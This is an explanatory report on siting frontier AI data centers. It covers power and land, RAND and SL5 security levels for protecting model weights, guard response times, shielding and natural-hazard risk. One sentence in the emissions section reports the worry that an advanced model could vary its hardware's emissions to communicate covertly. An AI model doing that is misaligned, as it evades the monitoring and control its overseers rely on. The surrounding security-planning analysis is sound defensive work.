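# Choosing sites for frontier AI data centers: location and security risk

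## How sites are chosen and what location changes about security

A frontier AI data center is a facility that trains or runs the most capable AI models. Its location affects who can spy on it, attack it, legally inspect it or cut off its power, and the owner can change little of this after it is built. Companies nevertheless choose sites mainly for other reasons, most importantly electricity.

These facilities differ from older data centers mainly in scale. Fortune (2026) describes the older type as a single city building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, while the new campuses can cover millions of square feet on hundreds or thousands of acres and need hundreds of megawatts, sometimes a gigawatt. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, reports in its overview *AI data centers* that the largest go from empty land to operation in under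 two years.

### What stands on the site

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example because so much about it is public. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that its computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts and that its capital cost is $31.2 billion. Most of the power in a campus like this goes to racks, which are cabinets full of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack is just over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans can't remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large cooling units outdoors. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages; the plans for one Anthropic site include 238.

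Analysts can identify an AI data center in satellite images because its outdoor cooling units are so large. Thousands of construction workers from many companies also know where it is and partly how it is built. A security plan for a site of this size should therefore assume that any serious adversary knows its location.

The most valuable asset in a frontier AI data center may be its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), gives a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a trained model. Both figures are old, but the large gap between them shows why weights are worth stealing. A thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed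 out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" because they run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone. A thief has to move them over a network, on a device or through some covert channel.

A training site makes models, and a serving site runs finished models to answer users' requests. The same buildings can do both. Training can take place far from the established data center markets because no customer is waiting for a fast reply, as the audit commission of Virginia's legislature (JLARC) noted in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). Whether serving needs to be near users depends on the application. JLARC attributes much of the industry's clustering around cities to latency, the time data takes to travel.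 Latency matters for self-driving cars and financial trades, but a chatbot can run almost anywhere. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a language model needs about 10 seconds to write a thousand words.

Serving and training sites also differ in their security risks. A serving site has to stay online for its customers, which limits how far the owner can isolate it, and each additional serving site holds another working copy of the model's weights. A training site needs less contact with the outside world, but an interruption there can halt training of the next model.

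### The ordinary search

A search usually begins with the AI developer deciding how much power it needs and by when, often together with a cloud company that will buy the chips and rent out the computing. *BYOP & Site Selection* (2026), by Kroll, a consultancy that advises on such searches, says that searches used to consider land first, then incentives, then utilities. The central concern is now time to power, which is the wait between choosing a site and receiving the electricity it needs.

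The utility influences the choice of site early, because it determines whether its lines and power plants can handle the new load and how long an upgrade will take. JLARC found that Virginia's utilities appear able to make a large customer wait when there is too little transmission capacity, but that their authority to do so is less clear when there is too little generation. Some developers shorten the wait by building their own gas plant, and the Abilene site runs on a mix of on-site gas and grid power.

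Land comes next, or at the same time. The site has to be large and flat, and a landlord or specialized developer often controls it before any AI company takes an interest. Telecommunications carriers determine what fiber-optic cable runs nearby. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022), written before the AI boom, ranked power and fiber as the top local criteria and added that buyers look for redundancy in both. Water usually comes from a local utility, while the state may control large withdrawals from rivers and aquifers. These steps affect one another. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes how putting computers at a site sets its power draw, which sets the cooling load and water use, which may reach a permit limit and rule out further expansion there.

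Taxes and permits, which governments control, also affect where companies build. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year 2023, and JLARC reports that companies weigh such terms over 15 to 20 years of ownership. Local officials control zoning, and the law firm Reed Smith advises developers to check first whether the local ordinance addresses data centers at all. In Virginia, at least, state environmental regulators limit how long data centers may run their diesel generators.

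The company with the most to lose from a theft can be far down this chain. According to the trade directory entry Baxtel's *Crusoe*, Lancium has the Abilene campus, Crusoe is developing the data center there for Oracle, and Oracle's customer is OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips. OpenAI can ask for protections in its contract, but a customer that arrives after the land deal has to accept the site already chosen.

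An ordinary site search considers some security risks, but mostly those that threaten the investment. JLARC lists political stability and low risk of natural disaster among the things the industry looks for. The siting model in *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) compares more than 4,000 regions of the world on energy, connectivity, water and land. For multinational investors, it adds a premium to the cost of capital in risky countries and excludes places where they may not get their money back. That premium would not reflect the risk of a foreign intelligence service renting the warehouse next door. The economic reason to expect this gap, according to IAPS, is that a private firm does not bear the full cost of a breach to its competitors or to national security, so it is likely to spend too little on preventing one.

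### Three harms and five levels

Theft means copying model weights or other secrets. Tampering means secretly altering a model, its training data or the equipment it runs on. Loss of service means the site stops working, whether from a bomb, a flood or a failed transformer. The same three risks appear in techUK's *Data Centre Security*, a copy of guidance that two British government security agencies wrote for data center owners. The agencies say the industry's worst-case planning tends to focus on outages and hardware failures, but they consider deliberate disruption less likely than attacks on the data. Data center engineers have long experience with loss of service but have had much less reason to think about a state that wants the building to keep running normally while it copies the secrets inside.

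The harms also differ in whether they can be undone. An owner can repair a burned substation and can often restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Tampering may be the worst of the three to deal with because the owner may not know it has happened. Thiergart argued that even slow, covert sabotage of a leading developer could make it lose its lead when weeks matter. That is a forecast about a race between states, and no recorded case exists to test it against.

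RAND's five security levels are the common scale for protection against theft. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 is meant for standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts disagreed sharply about what the top two levels require, and some doubted that any defense would seriously hinder an SL5 operation. In May 2025, Thiergart informally guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A draft standard for SL5 now exists. RAND designed the scale only for theft of model weights, so a building could meet SL5 and still be at risk of flooding.

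### What comes with the ground

Some exposures come with the site: natural hazards, neighbors, the law, the routes that power and fiber take, and the pool of people who live within commuting distance. The owner doesn't control these, but they can change. The plot beside Stargate Abilene, for example, was to be an expansion for OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest, and Microsoft eventually acquired it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, so OpenAI now has a competitor next door. A company can pay for a second fiber trench or offer higher wages, but it cannot change the site's fault lines or legislature. Higher wages may not be enough either, since Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get the leading engineers to move to the desert beside their machines.

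Owners can add the other security measures themselves. RAND's list for security level 2 (SL2) includes guards at the data center and a visitor log. SL3 adds regular sweeps for hidden devices, and SL4 adds some protection against TEMPEST attacks, in which attackers eavesdrop on the signals that electronic equipment gives off. By SL5, model weights that are not in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection. All the levels include encryption. RAND's summary lists include no requirements for the building's location, so the scale is a poor guide to choosing a site.

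Some of the protections that a developer can add to a site also need to be planned before construction. IAPS warns that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that some can't be adequately retrofitted. RAND likewise expects that SL4 may require changes to how companies set up data centers. For example, a developer can hire guards the week before opening, but shielding a finished hall requires construction around running machines.

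Strong protection against one threat doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a fence doesn't help against a lawful order to hand over data. The British guidance gives the example of Russia, where the domestic security service can compel a company to hand over data stored in the country and forbid it to tell the data's owner. RAND cautions that its analysis assumes a foreign thief, and that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose own intelligence services have a record of operating against domestic targets.

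The same location can reduce one security risk and increase another. A campus on ranch land forty miles from the nearest town is an awkward target for an intelligence service that needs people or equipment close by, because there are few buildings to rent and a strange van gets noticed. But its isolation makes it more vulnerable to armed saboteurs. The British guidance tells owners facing a forcible attack to deter, detect and delay, so that help has time to arrive. If, hypothetically, the fences and doors hold for fifteen minutes and the sheriff's deputies need forty, the attackers have twenty-five minutes inside. The campus may also depend on one transmission corridor and a couple of fiber routes, so that a single cut does real damage. Repairs can take longer too. When a faulty network configuration took Meta's services down for over six hours in October 2021, the outage was prolonged because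 engineers had to travel to the data centers to fix it by hand. A downtown site has nearly the opposite profile, with police nearby, several carriers in the street and hundreds of windows overlooking it.

The ranch's owner could, and perhaps should, pay for a private response force and a second fiber line. Putting a price on the location's weakness makes it easier to compare with the savings from cheap power.

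### Risk, and opponents who choose

To compare exposures at all, an assessor needs a common measure. The usual one defines risk as the probability of an event times its consequence. Adding this up over the events that could strike in a year gives the expected annual loss:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that event $i$ happens in a given year and $L_i$ is the loss it would cause. A flood with a 1 percent annual chance of ruining $3 billion of equipment adds $30 million to the expected annual loss. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such flood is about 18 percent. An owner can compare the expected loss with the price of higher ground or insurance, and the comparison is sound as long as the probabilities are accurate.

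Flood risk can be estimated separately for each site from decades of river measurements. A flood wall at a campus in Ohio does not make flooding more likely at the owner's other campus in Texas. But an adversary chooses where to strike based on what the defender has done, so protecting one campus can make an attack on the other more likely.

Suppose a developer keeps the same weights at two sites, and a capable thief would succeed 50 percent of the time at one and 5 percent at the other. If the thief knows which site is weaker, the chance of success is 50 percent, and spending heavily to cut the stronger site's figure to 1 percent doesn't change that. An analyst who assumes the thief is equally likely to choose either site would calculate that the spending lowered the average from 27.5 percent to 25.5. Attackers do try to learn which site is weaker, and the British guidance tells owners to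 expect careful reconnaissance because an attacker may not get a second chance.

The historical record is a weaker guide here too. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on detected cases will therefore be too low by an unknown amount. An analyst also can't infer much from the cost of developing an attack, because a state that already has the tools and trained people pays only the small extra cost of using them again.

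RAND got around this by asking experts a narrower question, which was how likely a single operation by an attacker of a given class is to succeed. This doesn't address whether anyone will try, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. But an assessor can still use the question to compare two sites. The likelihood of an attempt remains a judgment about some government's intentions, not a measurement, even when it is multiplied by a dollar figure.

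## Setting security requirements before looking for land

Security requirements are best written before a landlord offers a site, because afterwards every requirement threatens a particular deal. US government builders already work in this order. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) tells them that before they design a building, order materials or sign contracts, they should agree on security plans with the official who will approve the building.

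A site's security requirements depend on what it will hold and who wants it. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) recommends listing goals and losses first, then working out the constraints that prevent each loss, and only then choosing a design. For a training site, the losses might be that a foreign state copies the weights, that somebody alters the model unnoticed, or that training stops for a month. The risk of a state copying the weights leads to questions that rarely come up in an ordinary site search, such as how quickly guards can reach the hall and who controls the ground that the cables cross.

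Each requirement then becomes either a gate, which rules out any site that fails it, or a score, which ranks the sites that pass. Suppose an assessor marks two sites out of ten for power price, speed and guard response, and averages the marks. A remote site with 10, 10 and 1 averages 7 and beats a site with 6, 7 and 7, even though guards could never reach the remote site in time, so guard response should be a gate. A sensible rule is to use a gate where failure would permit one of the listed losses and the owner couldn't fix the problem later at a tolerable price. Developers should use gates sparingly, though, because six independent gates that each reject half the candidates leave about one site in 64.

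### The attacker in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most detailed public requirements for withstanding attacks by a state. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center operators. The draft came out in March as version 0.1, and a web copy updated on June 4 still has that number (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). It covers only measures with long lead times, such as construction and chip design. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, and a lab on an unsuitable site may not be able to do that.

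The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. That budget is about 3 percent of the estimated capital cost of Stargate Abilene, and it is easily enough to buy the land next to a data center.

This attacker's targets include "covered models" (the models that a developer decides need SL5 protection), research and software that would help somebody build a comparable model, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models. Thiergart and colleagues want to keep all of this secret, unaltered and available, which is a wider aim than that of RAND's original scale. They have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research.

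For the building itself, the SL5 draft relies on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms and buildings that hold its most sensitive information. These are called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), and agencies must accredit them before use, under *ICD 705 SCIFs* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The SL5 draft requires every machine with a network path to protected information to be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. How many of the ICD 705 rules apply depends on whether the developer wants to protect only against theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage, theft of research ideas and models that act on their own, but the draft doesn't list the rules for each case.

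ICD 705 suits offices better than data halls. Much of its wall specification is meant to stop people from overhearing conversations. A hall that draws hundreds of megawatts needs big pipes and cables through those walls, and every opening has to be built so that the enclosure stays intact. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with additions for AI data centers.

Their only direct advice on choosing land is that "security in depth" should inform site selection and building layout. The term means layers of protection that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the Red Zone. For government SCIFs, acceptable layers include a military base, a contractor's compound with a dedicated response force, a building with its own access controls, and a fenced compound with controlled gates. SCIFs outside the United States must have at least one.

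These layers can also make construction cheaper. A SCIF where classified material is left out in the room needs steel mesh or plywood inside its walls if it has no security in depth, but an ordinary soundproofed wall is enough if it does. A plot with room for a fence and a gatehouse may therefore save money on the building, and may also give guards more time to respond.

### How far away the guards can be

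Guards must respond to a Red Zone alarm within 5 minutes if the site uses open storage and within 15 minutes if it uses closed storage. Closed storage means staff lock the secrets in government-approved containers whenever they leave the room. Staff can't lock thousands of running racks in containers, so a data hall seems to count as open storage, although the draft doesn't explicitly classify it.

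Five minutes is a severe limit. Guards who average 60 km/h cover a kilometer a minute, so they must start within 5 km of the hall. That leaves no time for anyone to check the alarm and get into a vehicle. If this takes a time $t_0$, the greatest road distance is

$$d = v\,(T - t_0)$$

where $v$ is the guards' average speed and $T$ is the time limit. An allowance of two minutes cuts the 5 km to 3. Even if roads ran straight in every direction, the area in which the guards could be based would shrink from 79 square kilometers to 28. Under the 15-minute limit the same two minutes matter much less, reducing 15 km to 13.

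Sheriff's deputies forty minutes away would miss both limits, so a remote campus needs its own guards. The site then qualifies only if the owner can lawfully and affordably keep a response force there, and the distance to the nearest police station matters less. Even on-site guards can be too slow on a large campus. A square campus of 1,000 acres is about 2 km on each side, and driving along its edges to the opposite corner takes 8 minutes at 30 km/h. Moving the guardhouse to the middle halves the drive, but with two minutes for dispatch the guards still take six minutes to reach the corners, which is a minute too long. A campus this large may need several guard posts, or a layout that keeps the sensitive halls together.

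An open-storage site might still qualify for the longer limit, because the government specification says the approving official may extend the response time to a maximum of 15 minutes on the grounds of security in depth. For a SCIF, that official answers to the intelligence community. Thiergart and colleagues give the role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, who could triple the permitted distance for a site where the company has already signed a power contract. That is a good reason to set the limit before the search starts.

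### What distance can do about emissions

The SL5 draft requires TEMPEST measures against eavesdropping on the computers' signals, including radio shielding around the Red Zone, equipment that stops anyone from reading the computers' activity off the power line, and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process covered models also need shielded enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of the power. These measures are partly meant to stop foreign spies, but Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly.

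Distance also weakens radio signals, so an owner might buy a wide buffer of empty land instead of relying on shielding. ICD 705 practice partly allows for this. A TEMPEST specialist orders shielding where signals are still too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", which is roughly the surrounding area where an eavesdropper couldn't practically operate or where the owner could find and remove one.

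But a buffer can't replace the shielded racks. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so moving a listener from 10 meters away to 1 kilometer weakens the signal by 40 decibels. To weaken it by 100 decibels through distance alone, starting at 1 meter, the owner would need 100 km of empty land. Distance also does little to weaken signals that leave along a power cable. A wide buffer should therefore raise a site's score, while shielding is a requirement for the building's design.

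The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also tells builders to identify the other occupants of shared and adjacent buildings, and warns that they may need extra measures near the diplomatic missions of countries with strong technical spying abilities. Private developers are at a disadvantage because the government's lists of threats by location are classified.

### Keeping the weights in one place

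The rule that most affects the choice of land concerns "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks for the machines that work directly with covered models. Each enclave sits inside a larger company network that has no outside connections. The enclave must be in a single physical facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 1 megabit per second, copying them out would take about 185 days. The draft doesn't specify a limit, so these figures are only an illustration.

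The developer may not connect enclaves at different facilities directly by network, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A training run that needs a gigawatt would therefore need it all at one facility, not split between two ordinary 500-megawatt sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule. They offer only one suggestion, which they call speculative, of carrying updates between sites once a day on physical media. They list the problem as an open question and ask for evidence that could change the requirement. Until they settle it, a developer aiming for SL5 should probably rule out any site that can't supply enough power at one facility, even though this leaves fewer sites and concentrates more of the company's computing in one place.

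It isn't entirely clear what counts as one facility under the SL5 draft. Its rules for enclave traffic between buildings suggest that a campus might qualify, but whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings is still undecided. The draft requires any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit and alarmed cable carriers, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. In practice, the owner should control all the ground between the buildings. A plot divided by a public road or railway would be a poor choice because somebody else could dig there.

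The same rules make SL5 unsuitable for ordinary public serving, since the protected network can't have any publicly accessible parts. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 serving sites with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit wider use.

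A developer could instead serve the public from less secure buildings, but only with a model that it has decided doesn't need SL5 protection. If those buildings held the same weights as the more secure site, a thief would target them instead. SL3 might be enough for the public model. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that a company can introduce them within 6 to 12 months, so much of the work could wait until after the developer chooses a site.

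### What commercial standards cover

The main standards for data center buildings are TIA-942 in the United States, EN 50600 in Europe and ISO/IEC 22237, an international series developed from the European one. They cover physical security, but buyers know them mostly for grades that describe how well a site keeps running when equipment fails. A top grade is weak evidence that a site could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying model weights.

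*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) surveyed widely used information security and data center standards and found that the most common ones were not designed for AI training. Of the gaps it identified, the most relevant to siting is emissions, for which current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls outside classified environments.

Checkpoints, the saved copies that let a training run restart after a failure, are another gap because each is also a portable copy of the model. A backup store in another town therefore needs the same protection as the training hall, and the developer should put it through the same gates. The foundation also found that ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of traffic between AI chips. This could make an intruder inside the cluster hard to spot, so the layers of security outside it would matter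 more.

The foundation proposes starting with an existing set of controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and adding what AI training needs. Thiergart and colleagues also build on NIST's controls. Comer and Young, however, conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefit. They prefer a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking, few people and service that can tolerate delays. Such a site could go on remote land with poor fiber and a small workforce, but it would be useless for a public chatbot.

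Newer standards work has concentrated on the computers. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a European specification for access control, encryption and the separation of customers who share chips. NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July and took comments until September 25. The draft focuses on access, management, computation and data storage, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

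### What the draft leaves open

The SL5 draft is not law, so a private developer can ignore it. ICD 705 doesn't bind private developers either, because ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, the standard that implements it, applies to the intelligence community. The SL5 draft could still become binding through contracts. It uses NIST's format, and Mondaq notes that earlier NIST publications became procurement requirements.

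Several open questions could change how much land or what kind of building a site needs. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how strict the TEMPEST classification should be, whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or how far Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression. They also ask whether a company's certification of its own building provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a security officer would be under pressure to approve a site the company has already paid for.

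Waiting for final answers could make it harder to hire specialist contractors. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to SIA (2026), a security industry association. AI developers who want SL5 buildings at about the same time may have to compete with SCIF projects for the same contractors.

### Requirements for a training site and a serving site

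The table applies these rules to an SL5 training site and to an SL3 serving site, which gives the public access to a model outside the SL5 group. An SL5 serving site would follow the training column but would need only enough power for its own enclave. The training site's rules on guards, shielding, enclaves and protected cables come from the SL5 draft. The other entries are examples, which a developer should replace with its own limits.

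| Requirement | Training site (SL5) | Public serving site (SL3) |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Covered models, checkpoints, research code | Finished models that the developer has not designated for SL5 |
| Who wants it | A leading state, with up to $1 billion and years to spend | Organized criminals and disloyal insiders |
| Power | Gate: enough for the largest planned run at one facility | Score: available megawatts, since several sites can share the work |
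| Guard response | Gate: 5 minutes including dispatch, or 15 if the developer approved that limit before the search | Score: faster is better |
| Layers around the hall | Gate: room for a fence, controlled gates and guard posts | Score: a separate building ranks above shared space |
| Emissions | Gate: a shielded design before construction starts. Score: width of the buffer | Score: distance from space that strangers can rent |
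| Cables between buildings | Gate: the owner controls the whole route | Score: fewer crossings of other people's land |
| Neighbors | Gate: the developer can identify adjacent occupants before buying | Score: fewer unknown occupants |
| Outside connections | Gate: the site can work without a public network connection. Score: quality of encrypted links to the company's other sites | Gate: two carriers on separate routes. Score: latency, where the application needs it |
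| Hazards and outages | Gate: the developer's own limit on the yearly chance of losing the hall | Score: how quickly other sites can take over |

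## Checking earthquakes, storms, floods, fire and heat

One requirement for a training site is a limit on the yearly chance of losing the hall. Natural hazards are the easiest threat to check against that limit, because governments publish decades of measurements. An assessor starts with a hazard map, which shows how often an area gets shaking, wind or flood water of a given strength. A site survey then adjusts the map's estimate for the plot, since soft soil or a low corner can make the plot more hazardous than its surroundings. Next, the owner chooses a design level, which is the strongest event the building should survive in working order. The remaining loss comes from stronger events, and from events that stop the site in another way, such as by cutting its power. The owner has to insure that loss, accept it or choose another site.

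### What a 100-year flood means

Engineers describe how rare an event is by its annual exceedance probability, which is the chance that an event of a given size or larger happens in one year. A "100-year flood" has an annual exceedance probability of 1 percent. The name suggests one flood per century, but two can come in consecutive years. If the annual probability is $p$, a site gets through one year without such an event with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ years with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one event is therefore

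$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Over 20 years, this gives:

| Event | Chance in one year | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 1% | 18.2% |
| 500-year flood | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 2,475-year earthquake | 0.04% | 0.8% |

The 2,475-year figure comes from how the US Geological Survey (USGS) draws its maps. USGS's *Hazard map from the 2023 50-state update* shows the level of shaking that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Putting $P = 0.02$ and $n = 50$ into the formula gives an annual probability of about 1 in 2,475.

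Suppose a site is designed to withstand up to the 100-year flood, the 500-year windstorm and the 2,475-year earthquake, and that these hazards are independent. The chance that at least one of them exceeds the design within 20 years is about 22 percent, and most of that comes from the flood. Raising the flood protection to the 500-year level would cut the total to about 8 percent, while strengthening the earthquake design instead would barely change it.

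The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same every year, which is reasonable for earthquakes but less so for weather in a warming climate. If the annual chance of a flood rises steadily from 1 to 2 percent over the 20 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 26 percent, compared with 18 percent if the annual chance stays at 1 percent.

### Damage and downtime

A natural hazard can wreck a data center or stop it from working while leaving the building intact. An assessor should estimate these losses separately, because they have different causes and remedies. *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026), by First Street, a company that sells climate-risk data, gives the 2025 Texas floods as an example of the second kind. Water damaged substations and transmission lines, so data centers ran on diesel generators for longer, and blocked access delayed maintenance. The report doesn't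 name any data center that failed, so the example illustrates how a flood can stop a dry building without showing how often that happens.

Backup equipment is most reliable when the fault is local. A generator can replace a failed grid connection until its fuel runs out, but a regional flood may also close the roads that fuel trucks use. The same flood could cut both of a site's grid connections if they run through the same valley.

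Downtime is expensive because AI chips lose their value quickly. If an owner spreads Epoch AI's estimated capital cost for Stargate Abilene, $31.2 billion, over five years, each idle day wastes about $17 million. If such a campus had a 0.2 percent annual chance of a flood that ruins $3 billion of equipment, the flood risk would add $6 million to its expected annual loss. A 10 percent annual chance of a three-day outage would add about $5 million. Building on higher ground would remove most of the expected flood loss but might not reduce the expected outage loss.

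### What the Texas A&M study found

In *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (2025), Esparza, Li and colleagues at Texas A&M University applied the hazard-map step to 2,660 data centers across the United States. They took the locations from a commercial directory and combined them with the National Risk Index, in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rates communities for natural hazards. They also used records of power outages from 2014 to 2022, which cover 3,044 of 3,226 counties and similar areas.

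The researchers then compared each census tract, a small area used for population counts, with its neighbors. A tract is a "hot spot" for a hazard if it and its neighbors all have high values, and a "cold spot" if they all have low ones. A statistical test called Moran's I showed that these clusters were unlikely to have formed by chance.

The study found 913 data centers (34 percent) in hurricane hot spots, 793 (30 percent) in tornado hot spots and 765 (29 percent) in earthquake hot spots. Hot spots for wildfire, river flooding and coastal flooding each contained between 251 and 275 data centers. Many data centers were in cold spots, including 1,157 in cold spots for hurricanes. The study also found 502 in hot spots for the number of power outages and 320 in hot spots for their duration.

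To suggest places to build, Esparza and colleagues looked at counties in cold spots for both outages and either hurricanes, earthquakes or tornadoes. They gave each county a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i - \min(x_i)}{\max(x_i) - \min(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the county's value for a feature such as flood risk, number of outages or social vulnerability, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. The fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Koochiching County in Minnesota (0.091) and Schoolcraft (0.095) and Houghton (0.096) counties in Michigan had the lowest scores. None of the 15 counties the study lists had a data center. The score leaves out the supply of power, fiber and workers, any of which might explain why these counties had none.

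A score of 0.091 only ranks a county against others and is not a 9.1 percent chance of anything. Even that ranking is doubtful, because the researchers gave earthquakes extra weight when they scored counties from the earthquake group, and did the same with the other hazards and their groups. Koochiching came from the earthquake group and Schoolcraft from the hurricane group, so the small gap between their scores may come from the weights.

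A bigger limitation for this purpose is that the underlying index's earthquake risk and loss scores don't give the chance that a particular building will fail. FEMA's *Earthquake* explains that the risk score compares a community with the rest of the country, and that the loss score covers expected damage to buildings and harm to people. A city full of old brick houses can therefore score badly even if a new data center there would survive the same shaking.

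The outage data have a similar problem. They are available only by county, so the researchers gave every tract in a county much the same values. The data also include customers who lost power for any reason, such as a tree falling on a neighborhood line. A large AI campus usually connects to high-voltage transmission, so many of those outages wouldn't affect it.

Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. Its text gives 796 data centers in tornado hot spots and 782 in earthquake hot spots, but its percentages match the table's counts of 793 and 765. The coastal flooding column adds up to 2,669 data centers, nine more than the study examined. The column for earthquakes combined with outages is identical to the column for earthquakes alone, so the claim that this combination has the most data centers in hot spots may result from a copying error. The study lists exactly 538 outages for each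 of three recommended counties in two states, which is hard to believe. The conclusion lists St. Louis County, Minnesota, among the best three, while the abstract lists Houghton instead.

None of this overturns the broad finding that many data centers are in hazardous regions, but a developer shouldn't choose a county from the list. The insurer MS Amlin used an even coarser measure, the state, which can contain both a hurricane coast and a sheltered interior. It found that 56 percent of 670 US projects, worth nearly $800 billion, were in states with high exposure to natural hazards (O'Rourke, 2026, *Most AI Data Centers Planned in Areas with High Natural Disaster Risk*). TechRadar reports that MS Amlin put only 3 percent in earthquake-prone areas, compared with Texas A&M's 29 percent. The insurer looked at planned sites and the university at existing ones, but different definitions of "earthquake-prone"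 probably explain much of the gap.

The National Risk Index is also going out of date. FEMA moved it into another planning tool in December 2025 (FEMA, 2025). GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, recommended that FEMA test how much the scores change when it makes significant changes to its data or methods. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, rejected the recommendation because it doesn't plan to keep updating the data. GAO replied that the index has to meet federal quality standards wherever it is kept.

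### Memphis and the New Madrid seismic zone

xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, near the New Madrid seismic zone, a group of faults under the Mississippi valley that produced earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 to 8 in 1811 and 1812. USGS's *Earthquake Hazard in the Heart of the Homeland* (2002) puts the chance of a repeat within 50 years at 7 to 10 percent, and the chance of at least a magnitude 6 at 25 to 40 percent. If the risk is constant, the chances over 20 years are roughly 3 to 4 percent and 11 to 18 percent. The figures for magnitude 6 and above overstate the risk to any one campus, because the zone is large and a magnitude 6 earthquake does serious damage only near its source.

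FEMA's county ratings could lead a developer to underestimate earthquake risk in Memphis. *Shelby County*, a page from an unofficial copy of FEMA's December 2025 index, lists cold waves, tornadoes and heat waves as the top-rated hazards in Memphis's county, with a combined expected loss of $181 million a year. But *Tennessee Natural Disaster Risk by County*, in the same copy, puts the county's total at $555 million, so about two-thirds of the expected loss comes from other hazards, probably including earthquakes. Each rating compares the county with other places, so its earthquake rating is relative to places like California.

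The site survey matters a lot in Memphis because the thick sediments under most of the New Madrid zone can make shaking at the surface many times stronger than in the rock below. USGS's 2023 national model covers some sedimentary basins in more detail, but the simplified map assumes the same firm ground everywhere. USGS warns that the local hazard may be greater than its maps show.

USGS's *Memphis Urban Seismic Hazard Maps, v2008* (2023) show the city in more detail. They give the levels of shaking with a 10 or 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, and the effects of hypothetical earthquakes of magnitude 6.2 and 7.7 northwest of the city. They also cover liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet, loose soil behave like a liquid, so foundations sink and buried pipes break. The developer still has to drill into the plot to check the ground, because conditions can change within a few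 hundred meters.

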